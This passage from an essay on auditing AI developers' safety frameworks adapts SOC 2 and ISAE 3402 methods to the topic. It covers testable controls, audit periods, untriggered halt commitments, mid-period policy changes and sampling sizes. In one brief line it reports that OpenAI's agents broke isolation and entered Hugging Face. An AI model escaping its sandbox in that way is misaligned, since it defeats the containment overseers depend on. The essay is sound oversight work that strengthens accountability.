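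Checking that the updates were complete is harder than checking that four exist in a year. The officer's own log would omit any report that the officer had ignored, so the auditor should compile a list of reports directly from each channel that staff can use. The auditor could also send a test report through each channel, with the Board's agreement, and interview staff in private about whether they had raised concerns. The auditor should then trace every report to the update for its quarter. If the updates covered eight of nine reports, there is one deviation in nine, and the Board would want to know what the missing report was about.

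Before the period starts, the company should also decide whether the Board gets an update in a quarter with no reports, whether an oral briefing counts, and which quarter a report belongs to if it arrives on the last day.

Governance controls like this one appeal to auditors. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into model, system and governance levels. They rate governance audits lowest on cost and on friction with deployment, and model audits highest on both. A company could therefore pass many tests of its meetings and updates without anyone testing the safeguards on its models.

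In a technical commitment from the same policy, Anthropic promises to keep its classifier guards, which screen what users ask and what the model answers, at least as robust as its first set. The population is all the traffic that the guards should have screened, and an auditor could use the system's logs to check whether they were running. To test robustness, the auditor also needs a way to measure it, a score for the original guards and a set of attacks to run against the current ones. Rerunning the original attacks would be a fair comparison but a weak test, because attackers have had time to find new methods.

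### "May" and "as appropriate"

The policy requires Anthropic to notify the Board promptly if the company substantiates a report and finds that it involves a material safety risk. Public notice in these cases is optional ("we may provide public notice of the same"). An auditor could check whether Anthropic notified the public in each case, but could not test this as a control, because the policy allows either outcome.

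The phrase "as appropriate" causes the same problem. Under the policy, Risk Reports, which are Anthropic's regular public assessments of the risks from its models, will include evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". If no outsider tested a model, the company can say that outside testing was not appropriate, and the auditor has no standard for disputing that.

Other vague words are easier to make testable. The company can set a number of days for the duty to notify the Board "promptly" and an interval for the promise to review its implementation "regularly".

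Some discretion over public notice is reasonable, because a notice could reveal a security weakness before the company has fixed it, or identify the employee who made the report. A company can keep this discretion and still have a testable control. For example, it could require the Responsible Scaling Officer and one other executive to decide within 30 days whether to give public notice, and to record their reasons. The auditor would check that they made each decision on time, without having to agree with it.

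Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with conditions that trigger an action. They also want reviewers to flag commitments that need more definition. The audit report should list these flagged commitments, because a reader who sees only a list of passes may assume the auditor tested the whole framework.

### The missing criteria

In SOC 2, a company writes its own controls, but the Trust Services Criteria determine what they have to cover. A company with no procedure for removing former employees' access still has to address that gap, even if it never promised such a procedure. There is no agreed equivalent of these criteria for catastrophic risk from AI.

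The developer's own framework is the most obvious substitute. It is specific to the company, and management can hardly object to a standard it wrote. But a company can improve its result by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to test its models every quarter and misses one quarter that year, while another promises to test once a year and does so. Only the first would have a deviation on its record, even though it tested three times as often.

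In a small case of this kind, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which would have made the same evaluations almost three months early. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality testing, and it may well have been right. But a compliance review provides no way to distinguish a sensible relaxation of the policy from a harmful one.

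Anthropic also does not commit to many of the more ambitious measures in its current policy. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger protections at certain capability levels, including security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. It describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments. This candor may be more useful than a promise the company would later break, but an auditor who tests only commitments will leave these items out.

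The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the advantage that developers cannot rewrite it, and the same text applies to every company that signs. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires companies to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. The Code does not specify who provides that assurance or how. An auditor could check that a company had assigned the responsibility and that the reports had reached the board, but would still need detailed controls to test the risk management itself.

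State laws are binding, and some define their terms more precisely than the frameworks do. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions with specific thresholds, such as the one in California's SB 53, to separate compliance documents. An auditor who read only the policy would therefore miss part of the company's legal obligations. But California's law largely requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the auditor would still mostly be testing the company's own commitments.

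*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, with the option to add criteria of their own. This would expose weak promises, but it would also make audits harder to compare, and a company might shop for an auditor with easy criteria. The paper calls for standard terms of engagement to prevent such shopping.

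A short, shared list of topics would help even before anyone agrees on how much risk is acceptable. It could require every developer to have controls on access to model weights, on testing before internal use and on reporting failures to the board. Developers would still write the controls themselves, but if a company had none for a listed topic, the auditor would report that as a finding rather than leave the topic out.

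### Why both reviews are necessary

Even with a common list, a framework would still need an adequacy review, because a developer could comply fully with a framework that would not prevent a catastrophe. A well-designed framework is also of little use if the developer doesn't follow it.

For example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An auditor testing a control that read "complete the evaluations by the deadline" could have passed these evaluations. Only someone who understands the tests can assess whether they would have detected a dangerous model. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities to be low, and an adequacy reviewer would examine that judgement.

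Each review also depends on the other. An adequacy reviewer might accept an argument that a model is safe because classifiers screen its traffic, but the argument fails if the classifiers were off for a week. An auditor who finds they were off for an hour needs someone to judge how much damage could have happened in that time.

Anthropic's policy provides for both kinds of review but does not treat them equally. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to assess whether it kept its "main procedural commitments". This review does not cover substantive outcomes. The policy does not list these commitments, so the reviewer and the company have to agree on them first.

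External reviewers of the Risk Reports assess adequacy by commenting on the company's reasoning and on the overall level of risk. The policy requires such a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, asks for one. GovAI calls the threshold for "highly capable" a very high bar. The company has gone further than this minimum. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR reviewed several Risk Reports over the past year and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

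### The boundary of the audit

An auditor also has to know which systems the controls apply to. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover models a company uses internally, since a model can cause harm without reaching a customer. An audit limited to commercial products could also leave out controls such as the isolation that failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model but only some internal ones. An internal model comes into scope when the company determines that its risks from misalignment or from automating research could significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the auditor accepts the company's list of in-scope models, the audit will cover only models the company has already flagged. The auditor should instead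 start from a full list of the models staff can run and check how the company classified each one.

Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days begin only when the determination is made, so a company could take four months to make it and still be on time. A second control that sets a deadline for the determination would close this gap.

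Variants of a model need separate attention because they can have different safeguards. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifier guards, and testing the ordinary product would not show how those accounts are controlled. The population should cover every version that someone can access, including fine-tuned versions and those with safeguards turned off for testing. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports. That is reasonable for a risk assessment, but two versions that behave almost identically can have different access rights.

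The boundary should also include outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's controls on granting and removing access should cover these evaluators as they cover staff. Anthropic could not rely on METR's own Type I report instead, because that report excludes developers' sandboxes. Third parties are an ordinary source of security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

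If a developer relies on an outside evaluation to decide whether to release a model, the evaluation is part of a control. The auditor has to check that the evaluators received the right version of the model and that the developer received their results before making the decision.

For cloud hosts, the auditor can use the carve-out method and rely on the host's SOC 2 report, as METR's auditor did with AWS. Relying on that report is a larger assumption when the developer's model weights sit on the host's machines. The report shows how the host met its commitments to customers in general, which may not include protection against the attackers in the developer's framework. The inclusive method would bring the host's controls into the audit, but it requires the host's cooperation.

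### What a developer's SOC 2 report can contribute

AI developers already commission security audits. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose SOC 2 and ISO security certifications through their trust centres, the web pages where they describe their security. Companies often share the full reports only under confidentiality agreements, so an assessor of the safety framework should request them at the start.

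A Type II report on customer-data security can save that assessor a good deal of work. In 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of the security it planned for more dangerous models. Many of the measures were ordinary, such as patching employees' devices, keeping an inventory of software and reviewing changes to infrastructure. If a SOC 2 auditor has tested these measures over the same period, the assessor can use the results instead of repeating the tests.

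The assessor first has to check that the two audits cover the same systems. A report on the service that stores customers' conversations may leave out the research clusters where the company trains its models and keeps unreleased weights. Anthropic also planned to require more than one person to authorize access to weights, and to use fake weights as bait for intruders. A report written for customers might include neither measure.

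Even a report that covers the right machines does not show how strong an attacker the controls could stop. An auditor may find that managers reviewed access rights every quarter and still not know whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. Someone has to test that separately, for example by hiring specialists to attempt the theft. The report also does not cover the framework's commitments on dangerous-capability tests, release decisions and updates to the Board. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing assurance extends to compliance with safety frameworks.

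The exceptions in a SOC 2 report are worth rereading with the safety framework in mind. An account that stayed open for eleven days may have been a minor problem for customer data but a serious one if its owner could copy model weights.

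## Choosing the period, and commitments that were never triggered or were rewritten

Once a developer's controls are specific enough to test, the developer and the auditor have to agree on the dates the report will cover. *Frequently Asked Questions About SAS 70 Versus SSAE 18 and SSAE 16*, by the large accounting firm CLA, says a Type II period typically lasts six months to a year. The closest written rule is in ISAE 3402, the international standard for reports on controls that affect customers' financial statements. It does not govern SOC 2, but it uses the same two types of report. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), a Type II report ordinarily covers at least six months. An auditor who covers less may give the reason in the report. For example, the company may have hired the auditor late, the system may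 be new, or the controls may have changed so much that one report could not sensibly cover both versions.

SOC 2 has no such minimum. Like Iterative's report, QuesTek Innovations' *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2025) covers only three months, from 27 November 2023 to 26 February 2024. A company can also start with a short period and lengthen it later, as the British IT provider ANS Group did. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2023) covers the six months to 31 July 2023. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) starts the next day and covers a full year, and its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers the year after that, so the three reports cover thirty months without a gap.

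An AI developer should copy ANS Group, mainly because its audit periods have no gaps between them. Major releases typically come more than three months apart, so a developer that chose a three-month period could pick one without a release, and the auditor would never test the release process. Back-to-back periods prevent this because every release falls within one of them.

The developer should also fix the dates in advance. Under ISAE 3402, an auditor may accept a change of scope partway through only if the company has a reasonable justification. The standard's example of an unreasonable justification is wanting to drop something that would probably make the auditor's opinion less favorable. An auditor should likewise refuse a developer that asks in November to end its period in October. An earlier edition of the AICPA's SOC 2 guide has twelve paragraphs on requests to extend or modify the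 period, according to the contents list on the website of the bookseller World of Books.

The auditor also needs to be in place before the period starts. Some controls leave no trace that anyone can check afterwards, so ISAE 3402 has auditors test them at various times during the period. For an AI developer, one example might be a rule that two people watch a risky experiment while it runs, since an auditor who arrives at the end of the period can only ask whether they did.

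### Several models in one period

A year-long audit of a frontier developer will usually cover several major models. Suppose the audit covers a calendar year in which the company releases models in February, June and October. The auditor can test the Board's quarterly updates once for the whole company, but has to check the release tests for each model, because staff may follow the process carefully for the first release and rush it for the third.

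The safeguards on each model will also have operated for different lengths of time. By 31 December, those on the October model will have run for less than three months, which readers could not tell from an opinion that controls worked "throughout the year". The report should give the dates covered for each model beside the test results. If a safeguard on the October model failed for nine days, readers could then see that it had failed for about a tenth of its time in service.

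Some releases will be prepared in one period and completed in the next. If staff run the dangerous-capability tests in December and release the model in January, each year's auditor could assume that the other will examine the release. The simplest rule is to assign a release to the period in which it happens and have that period's auditor examine every step that led to it, including those from the previous year.

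Under ISAE 3402, auditors can't test a control less because it worked in an earlier period, although known failures may be a reason to test more. This rule makes sense for AI developers because they may have replaced the staff, the model and the testing software since the last audit.

### Calendar and release timing

Homewood and colleagues list ad hoc, time-based and event-based reviews. They suggest ad hoc timing only for a company that wants a minimal review, and a review every 12 months for anything more ambitious.

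If every developer's annual report covers the same calendar year, readers can compare the results and easily notice a missing report. But the results arrive late. The auditor for minware, a small software company, signed its report two months after a twelve-month period ended, so readers waited fourteen months for the results from the first days. An AI developer could release three or four models in that time.

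A release-based audit starts when a developer begins testing a model and ends some time after launch. Its results arrive while people are still deciding whether to use the model, and it concentrates on the decisions that matter most. But it leaves out the weeks between releases, when staff may be using a more capable model internally. It also gives the developer a reason to describe a major release as a minor update. Developers that release more often would also have more audits, which makes their records hard to compare with those of developers that release less often.

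Brundage and colleagues would time audits according to how fast the subject of the audit changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, such as how a model behaves through its public interface.

For a Type II equivalent, the best arrangement is probably a fixed calendar year with a short review after each major release. The auditor would publish the release results quickly, then include them in the annual report, where all releases form one population. This would cost more than an annual audit alone, but the extra cost is limited because the auditor would have to test each release anyway. While preparing the annual report, the auditor could also look for undeclared releases.

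### When a finding should lapse

Even results reported promptly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit conclusion should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the model. If one of those changes materially, the finding would automatically lose its status or drop to a lower one until an auditor reviews it. They cite precedents in information security, where certified organizations must maintain their controls continuously, and in aviation, where an organization must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

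The argument is strong where readers use a report to judge the present. Suppose an auditor finds that classifiers screened all traffic to a model from January to March. In May the developer starts selling the model through a second cloud platform with a different filter. A customer on the new platform might rely on the audit without realizing that the auditor never tested that filter. A validity condition would make this clear.

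However, the conditions could make audits much harder to compare. Findings about a developer that updates its models every two weeks would lapse more often than findings about one that updates twice a year, even if the first developer controlled its updates better. If each company negotiated its own conditions, the findings with the loosest conditions would stay valid longest. A developer might also delay improving a safeguard because the change would suspend its rating. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification.

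Much of the conflict goes away once the report separates its results from any claim about the present. If staff followed the release process on all three occasions in 2026, that remains true whatever happens in 2027. The table of results should therefore stay as it is, with the same period for every developer, and only a claim that the findings still apply should lapse.

The same few conditions could apply to every developer. A developer might have to give public notice when it removes or weakens a safeguard the auditor tested, when a model crosses a capability threshold, or when a new version of the framework changes a tested commitment. The notice would suspend only the affected line of the report. The next auditor could compare the notices with the developer's change records to check for missing ones.

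### Commitments that never came due

Several of the most important promises in safety frameworks are conditional. A developer may promise to halt development, or to add stronger safeguards, if a model passes a capability threshold. If no model passes it in a given year, the auditor has no halt or added safeguards to test.

SOC 2 auditors often meet a minor version of this problem. The older edition of the AICPA guide has a paragraph on controls that did not need to operate during the period. According to *A Breakdown of the Latest SOC 2 Guidance Revisions (October 2022)* (2023), by the audit firm Schellman, the October 2022 edition explains how to assess such controls, present them in the report and describe their possible effect on the opinion. It also covers controls that operated only before the period began. For example, an AI developer might decide in December that a model is below a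 threshold, then rely on that decision throughout the following year.

minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) shows what readers get in practice. Its controls for criterion CC6.5, which deals with removing data from equipment before a company stops protecting it, had no occasion to operate in the year to 30 September 2025. Management stated this in its assertion. The auditor, CBIZ CPAs, repeated it in an "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which draws attention to something without changing the opinion, and added that it had not tested whether those controls worked. The opinion itself has no qualification. It still states that the controls in the description "operated effectively throughout the period".

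This hardly matters for minware. But if an AI developer's auditor used the same layout, the auditor would state that the controls had operated effectively even though the promise to halt had never been tested. Only readers who studied the paragraph above the opinion would know this. An audit of a safety framework should exclude untriggered commitments from the opinion on operation and list them next to it, with a conclusion on their design only.

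The auditor also has to check that the commitment was never triggered. In *Attestation of non-occurrence*, Micah Spieler of Strike Graph, a compliance software vendor, advises companies in Type I audits to upload a text file stating that the control has not yet had occasion to run. That may be enough for disposing of old laptops, but it is not enough for a capability threshold, because the company itself judges whether a model has reached it. If no halt occurred, every model may have been safely below the threshold, the tests may have been too weak to detect one above it, or managers may have seen a worrying result and explained it away.

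ISAE 3402's concept of indirect controls, which are controls that other controls depend on, is useful here. In its example, a manager reviews a report of sales that exceeded customers' credit limits. The review is only as good as the report, so the auditor may also need to test how the company produces the report. A promise to halt similarly depends on the evaluations that would reveal the need for a halt. Those evaluations take place for every model, so the auditor can test them even in a year with no halt.

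For the halt itself, there are only substitutes.

| Substitute | What the auditor does | What a pass supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Gives decision-makers a fictional result above the threshold and times their response | Staff know their roles and are able to stop the work | Whether they would stop real work at a real cost |
| Test of the trigger | Puts a model or result known to be above the threshold through the evaluation process | The process detects the result and reports it to the right people | What those people would do next |
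| Inspection of readiness | Checks that the safeguards, the means of stopping a run and the authority to use it all exist | The response is well designed and in place on that date | Whether it would still be in place, and used, when needed |

A drill can uncover real failures. For example, the person with authority to stop a training run may be on holiday with no deputy, or may not know whom to call. But stopping is easier in a drill than in a real case, where the evidence would probably be ambiguous, a competitor might be about to release its own model, and stopping could cost the company a great deal of money. If the framework requires an annual drill, the auditor can report that the drill took place, just as METR's auditor could check METR's yearly test of its incident response plan, but that isn't evidence that the company would stop training in a real case.

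The test of the trigger is the most valuable of the three, because the evaluation process operates during the period and the auditor can report how well it worked. But the test does not cover what management does once it has to act. Inspecting readiness is close to what a Type I auditor does, and ISAE 3402 states that seeing a manual control in place at one time provides no evidence that it operates at other times.

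The standard is more lenient about automated controls. Software does the same thing every time unless someone changes it, so checking an automated control's design and installation may also count as evidence that it operated, if the controls over changes to the software are sound. A developer could use this by configuring its computing cluster to refuse any large training run without a signed finding that the previous model was below the threshold, instead of committing to halt if a model passes it. This gate would operate several times a year, and the auditor could test it by trying to start a run without the signature. However, a person would still have to make the finding, and a year in which every model was found to be below the threshold would not show that anyone was prepared to report one above it.

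The auditor could report that the commitment to halt was not triggered between 1 January and 31 December, that the evaluations meant to trigger it were run on all four models, and that staff completed one drill in six hours. The auditor should add that these facts do not support an opinion on whether the company would halt. Readers could then decide how much to trust the commitment.

### GPT-6 Astra

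In 2026 a model reached one of these thresholds. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet strengthened security controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the level, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

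According to the public account, OpenAI acted before it was certain, as a cautious framework should lead it to do. An auditor would still need to know when the duty to act began. In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised sufficient safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and also during development for models at the Critical level. That duty began on 1 September if it starts when OpenAI declares that a model has reached the level. If it starts when OpenAI can no longer rule the level out, it began at least 25 days earlier, and possibly before the public statement.

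| What the auditor has to establish | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Which rules applied on each date | Every version of the framework in force, with its approval and effective dates |
| When evidence of Critical capability first appeared | Time-stamped evaluation logs, the exact model version tested, and messages passing on the results |
| Who assessed the evidence and who decided | Papers and minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership's decision and any disagreement |
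| What the new security requirements were | The approved text, its effective date and the systems it covered |
| Whether all the work that fell short had stopped | A complete list of jobs using Astra, with stop times and access logs |
| Whether work resumed only after meeting the requirements | An approval and a security check for each job, with restart times |
| Whether the safeguards were ready before release | Test results for the safeguards, the release approval and the list of first customers |

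The list of jobs is the most important of these records. The auditor should take it from the software that allocates computing power, not from project managers. Suppose it shows 60 jobs using Astra on 7 August, 45 of which did not meet the new requirements. If 43 stopped by the deadline and two kept running over the weekend, there are two deviations in 45. The auditor would also check some of the 15 jobs that were allowed to continue, since someone had to decide that they met the requirements.

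According to Schellman's summary of the 2022 guidance, when a control consists of someone reviewing information, auditors now ask who did the review, what they considered, what would have made them investigate further and how they resolved what they found. To assess the Astra decision itself, the auditor would want to see what the Safety Advisory Group had treated as enough evidence to act, preferably in a document written before the results arrived. Minutes written in September about a decision in August are weaker evidence than messages sent at the time.

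With reliable time stamps, the auditor can check fairly easily whether the steps happened in the right order, but checking whether they happened on time also requires a deadline. If the framework doesn't limit the number of days between a worrying result and a formal decision, the auditor can report that the decision took 25 days but can't call it late.

The case also shows that a period can end just before an important event. If OpenAI's period had ended on 31 August, the report would have covered the pause but missed the declaration by one day. ISAE 3402 reduces this problem by having auditors ask about important events between the end of the period and the date of the report. If the company doesn't disclose such an event, the auditor must. The tests of the release in September would still have to wait for the next report.

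If the records were in order, the auditor could report that the commitment operated as described the one time it came due. The next year's report could not count that as evidence for its own period, but it could refer readers to the earlier report.

### When the policy changes during the period

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). More revisions followed, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

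The AICPA guide to SOC 2 audits has a section on testing superseded controls, which are controls that a company replaces during the audit period. The auditor tests the old control up to the change and the new one after it. In an audit of calendar 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would apply to the first 54 days, version 3.0 and its early revisions to the next 134, and version 3.4 to the rest of the year unless Anthropic replaces it.

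For those first 54 days the auditor would treat the pledge to pause as in force, and would check whether any model reached a point at which the old policy required safeguards that Anthropic didn't have. If one did on 20 February, the new version four days later would not cancel the duty to pause. If none did, the auditor should list the pledge as never triggered, but still test the evaluations that would have triggered it.

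A failure under the old rules also stays in the report after the rules change. ISAE 3402 advises auditors to include deviations even when the company has since removed the control from its description. Under this approach, the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024 would count as a deviation even though its next policy allowed a longer interval.

Some duties will begin under one version of the framework and end under another. An evaluation might start on 15 February under version 2.2 and finish on 10 March under version 3.0, which has different rules for reporting the result. The developer should include a short transition clause for such cases when it adopts the new version. Without one, the auditor should apply the version in force when the duty arose, since otherwise the developer could escape a duty by rewriting it before the deadline.

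The change itself is a question of design. If a software company replaces a quarterly review of access rights with a monthly automated one, the auditor checks whether the new control meets the same criterion, and it often does. Dropping a pledge to pause is different because the commitment disappears along with the control. An auditor who measures controls only against the company's current commitments would find nothing wrong with dropping the pledge.

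If a company changes a commitment during the period, the report should at least describe the change. Under ISAE 3402, the company's description of its system has to include relevant details of changes during the period, and the auditor asks specifically about them. For a safety framework, the report should print the old and new wording together, with the date of the change, the people who approved it and the company's reasons. The auditor should also say whether any model was close to triggering the old commitment when the company removed it, because dropping a commitment a month before it would have been triggered is quite different from dropping it years ahead.

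Whether the new policy is worse is a matter for an adequacy review. Anthropic could argue that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. A reviewer might agree, or might conclude that the old pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did.

A developer could try to avoid this disclosure by dating each new version to the first day of a period, so that no report contains a change. The AICPA guide has a separate entry for changes between periods. An auditor of safety frameworks should follow it by comparing the policy on the first day of the period with the policy on the day before.

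OpenAI's auditor would need the same comparison. Axios reported in August that the company planned to revise its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). If any part of the revision took effect between 7 August and 1 September, the auditor would have to test how OpenAI handled Astra under two sets of rules.

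## Testing the controls and reporting the result

The auditor can begin testing once they know which version of each rule applied on which dates. The four methods that the PCAOB ranks (inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance) are all useful for testing an AI developer's controls.

### The four kinds of test

Inquiry means asking people. The auditor might ask the engineer who runs the biological-weapons evaluations what she does when a run crashes halfway, and whether anyone could release a model without her results. Observation means watching the work, such as by sitting beside a reviewer who is going through flagged accounts. Inspection means reading records. To check whether a safety committee approved a model before its release, the auditor would compare the time of the approval with the time the model first answered a customer's request.

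The auditor re-performs a sample of the dangerous-capability evaluations from the period, using the exact model version that staff tested and the same questions, tools, settings and scoring. The developer therefore has to keep old model versions and configurations. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a gap between the scores is acceptable. If the developer recorded 31% and the auditor gets 33%, the original result is probably sound. If the auditor gets 50%, the developer may have run a different test from the one it described, or recorded the wrong number. A matching score shows only that staff ran the evaluation as described, not that it was a good test.

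Observation is limited as a test because people take more care when an auditor is watching. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior" around scheduled reviews. The PCAOB has auditors vary their tests from year to year so that the client can't predict them, and an auditor of an AI safety framework could do the same by visiting the night shift unannounced.

The PCAOB's rule against relying on inquiry alone is worth keeping. As Homewood and colleagues explain, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, think that speaking up won't change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Everyone at a company may also have a reason to keep quiet if they stand to gain from a product launch or a rise in the company's value. Honest staff can also be wrong. For example, an engineer may believe that every evaluation finished without knowing that one failed overnight.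 Protiviti's *PCAOB Issues Staff Update and Preview of 2019 Inspection Observations* lists cases in which professional auditors neglected the rule, relying on what a client's staff told them without corroborating it.

Interviews are still useful because employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. The PCAOB also lets auditors conclude that a control is failing on less evidence than they need to conclude that it is working, so an admission needs less support than a denial. If the engineer says she skipped an evaluation in March and the March logs contain no run, the auditor has found a deviation. The auditor would have to check every release to confirm a claim that she never skipped one.

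### Checking the developer's lists

To find missing items, an auditor has to sample from a list that would include them. *Sampling in Compliance Tests*, a chapter from an old edition of the AICPA's sampling guide, uses the example of a company that is supposed to bill for everything it ships. An auditor who samples the bills will never find an unbilled shipment, so the sample has to come from the shipments. Similarly, an auditor who samples an AI developer's evaluation reports will see only releases that were evaluated. To find releases that nobody evaluated, the auditor has to sample the releases.

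The developer will usually supply the list of releases, and the auditor should compare it with records kept for other purposes. Billing systems record which model versions customers paid to use. Deployment logs show when each version went live, and the software that allocates computing power shows which versions staff ran internally. A version that appears in the billing records but not on the developer's list needs an explanation. For lists of incidents, the auditor can look for gaps in the ticket numbers and search the on-call engineers' messages for problems that never got a ticket.

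Under *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG), auditors check completeness through reconciliations of this kind. They also treat locations with significantly different controls as separate populations. An AI developer that sells a model through two cloud platforms with different filters should therefore expect auditors to draw two samples.

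If a record is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts the item as a deviation because, as *Sampling in Compliance Tests* argues, the document is often the only evidence that anyone performed the control. Without this rule, a company could improve its results by losing files, though the rule may seem harsh on a company that did the work and lost the record.

Before seeing any results, the auditor also has to define what counts as one item. Suppose a developer makes twelve releases, each requiring four evaluations, and misses one evaluation. The deviation rate is about 2% if each evaluation is an item (one in 48), but about 8% if each release is an item (one in twelve). If the developer's commitment is that no model goes out without full testing, the release is the right item to count.

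### What access the tests require

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's sources of information into four tiers and rate how confidential each source is. The table shows which tests each tier allows.

| Tier | Examples | Tests it allows | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, on how the company intends to govern itself | Organization charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | Inquiry, inspection | Public to medium |
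| Procedural, on how it implements its policies | Approval emails, request tickets, internal reports, interviews with process owners | Inquiry, inspection | Low to medium |
| Operational, on daily work | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, walkthroughs | Inquiry, observation, inspection | Low to high |
| Technical, on models and infrastructure | System logs, evaluation results, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | Inspection, re-performance | Mostly high |

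Much of the strongest evidence is in the technical tier, which companies are least willing to share. For a company with moderate ambitions, Homewood and colleagues suggest structural and procedural sources plus staff interviews. An auditor could use those to check whether the Board received its quarterly updates, but not whether the classifiers were running in March. An audit of technical safeguards needs material from all four tiers.

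The companies' caution is reasonable. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's stored banking data. Developers can reduce this risk by logging every file the auditor opens, keeping sensitive papers in a reading room and splitting duties within the audit team. For many tests, the auditor doesn't need a copy of the data. An employee can run the auditor's query on the company's machine while the auditor watches, and the auditor can take away only the counts.

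### How many items to test

Some controls operate thousands of times a year, so the auditor draws a random sample. The sample size depends on the tolerable deviation rate, which is the highest failure rate the auditor would accept, and on how confident the auditor wants to be that the true rate is lower.

Suppose staff failed to follow a procedure in a proportion p of all cases. The chance that one randomly chosen case is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor sets p to the tolerable rate and picks a sample large enough that a clean result would be unlikely if the true rate were that high. With confidence C, this means that (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 1 − C, which gives:

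n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 items.

| Tolerable deviation rate | Items needed at 95% confidence, if none deviates |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The auditor needs a larger sample if the plan allows for one deviation, because the chance of finding one or none must then be no more than 5%. With a tolerable rate of 5%, this takes 93 items.

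The auditor should choose between sample sizes of 59 and 93 before starting. Suppose the auditor plans for 59, finds one deviation, and then tests another 34, passing the control if there are no more. If the true rate is 5%, this procedure passes the control about 7.5% of the time, instead of the 5% the auditor intended. The stricter course, after one deviation in 59, is to report that the sample doesn't support a 5% limit. HUD OIG requires auditors to report all exceptions, but doesn't require them to expand a test when they find one.

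Many audits use smaller samples than these. HUD OIG's minimum is 25 items for a less important requirement in a large population. According to the AICPA guide's tables, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, finding no exceptions in 25 items is consistent with a failure rate of up to 8.8% at 90% confidence, or 11.3% at 95%. A reader who sees "25 tested, no exceptions" could easily take it as much stronger evidence than it is.

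Once a population is large, its size has little effect on the sample needed. *Sampling in Compliance Tests* treats any population above 5,000 as infinite, so a developer with 200,000 flagged accounts needs no larger a sample than one with 20,000. With small populations, sampling saves the auditor little work. A test that requires 93 items from a large population requires 45 from a population of 50.

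How the auditor picks the items also matters. If the auditor takes every seventh day's records starting on a Tuesday, the sample will contain only Tuesdays and miss whatever happens at weekends. The formula assumes that the auditor chooses individual items at random, so it doesn't hold if the auditor picks a few shifts and tests every case in them. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which US federal auditors use, generally has auditors consult a sampling specialist when a test involves complex statistics.

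A tolerable rate of 5% is hard to justify for some AI controls. Financial auditors can accept a few missing approvals partly because they also check the account balances directly, and because a payment without a signature may still be correct. An AI auditor often has no equivalent second check. Where logs are electronic, the auditor can instead test every item with a script and sample only the parts that need human judgement.

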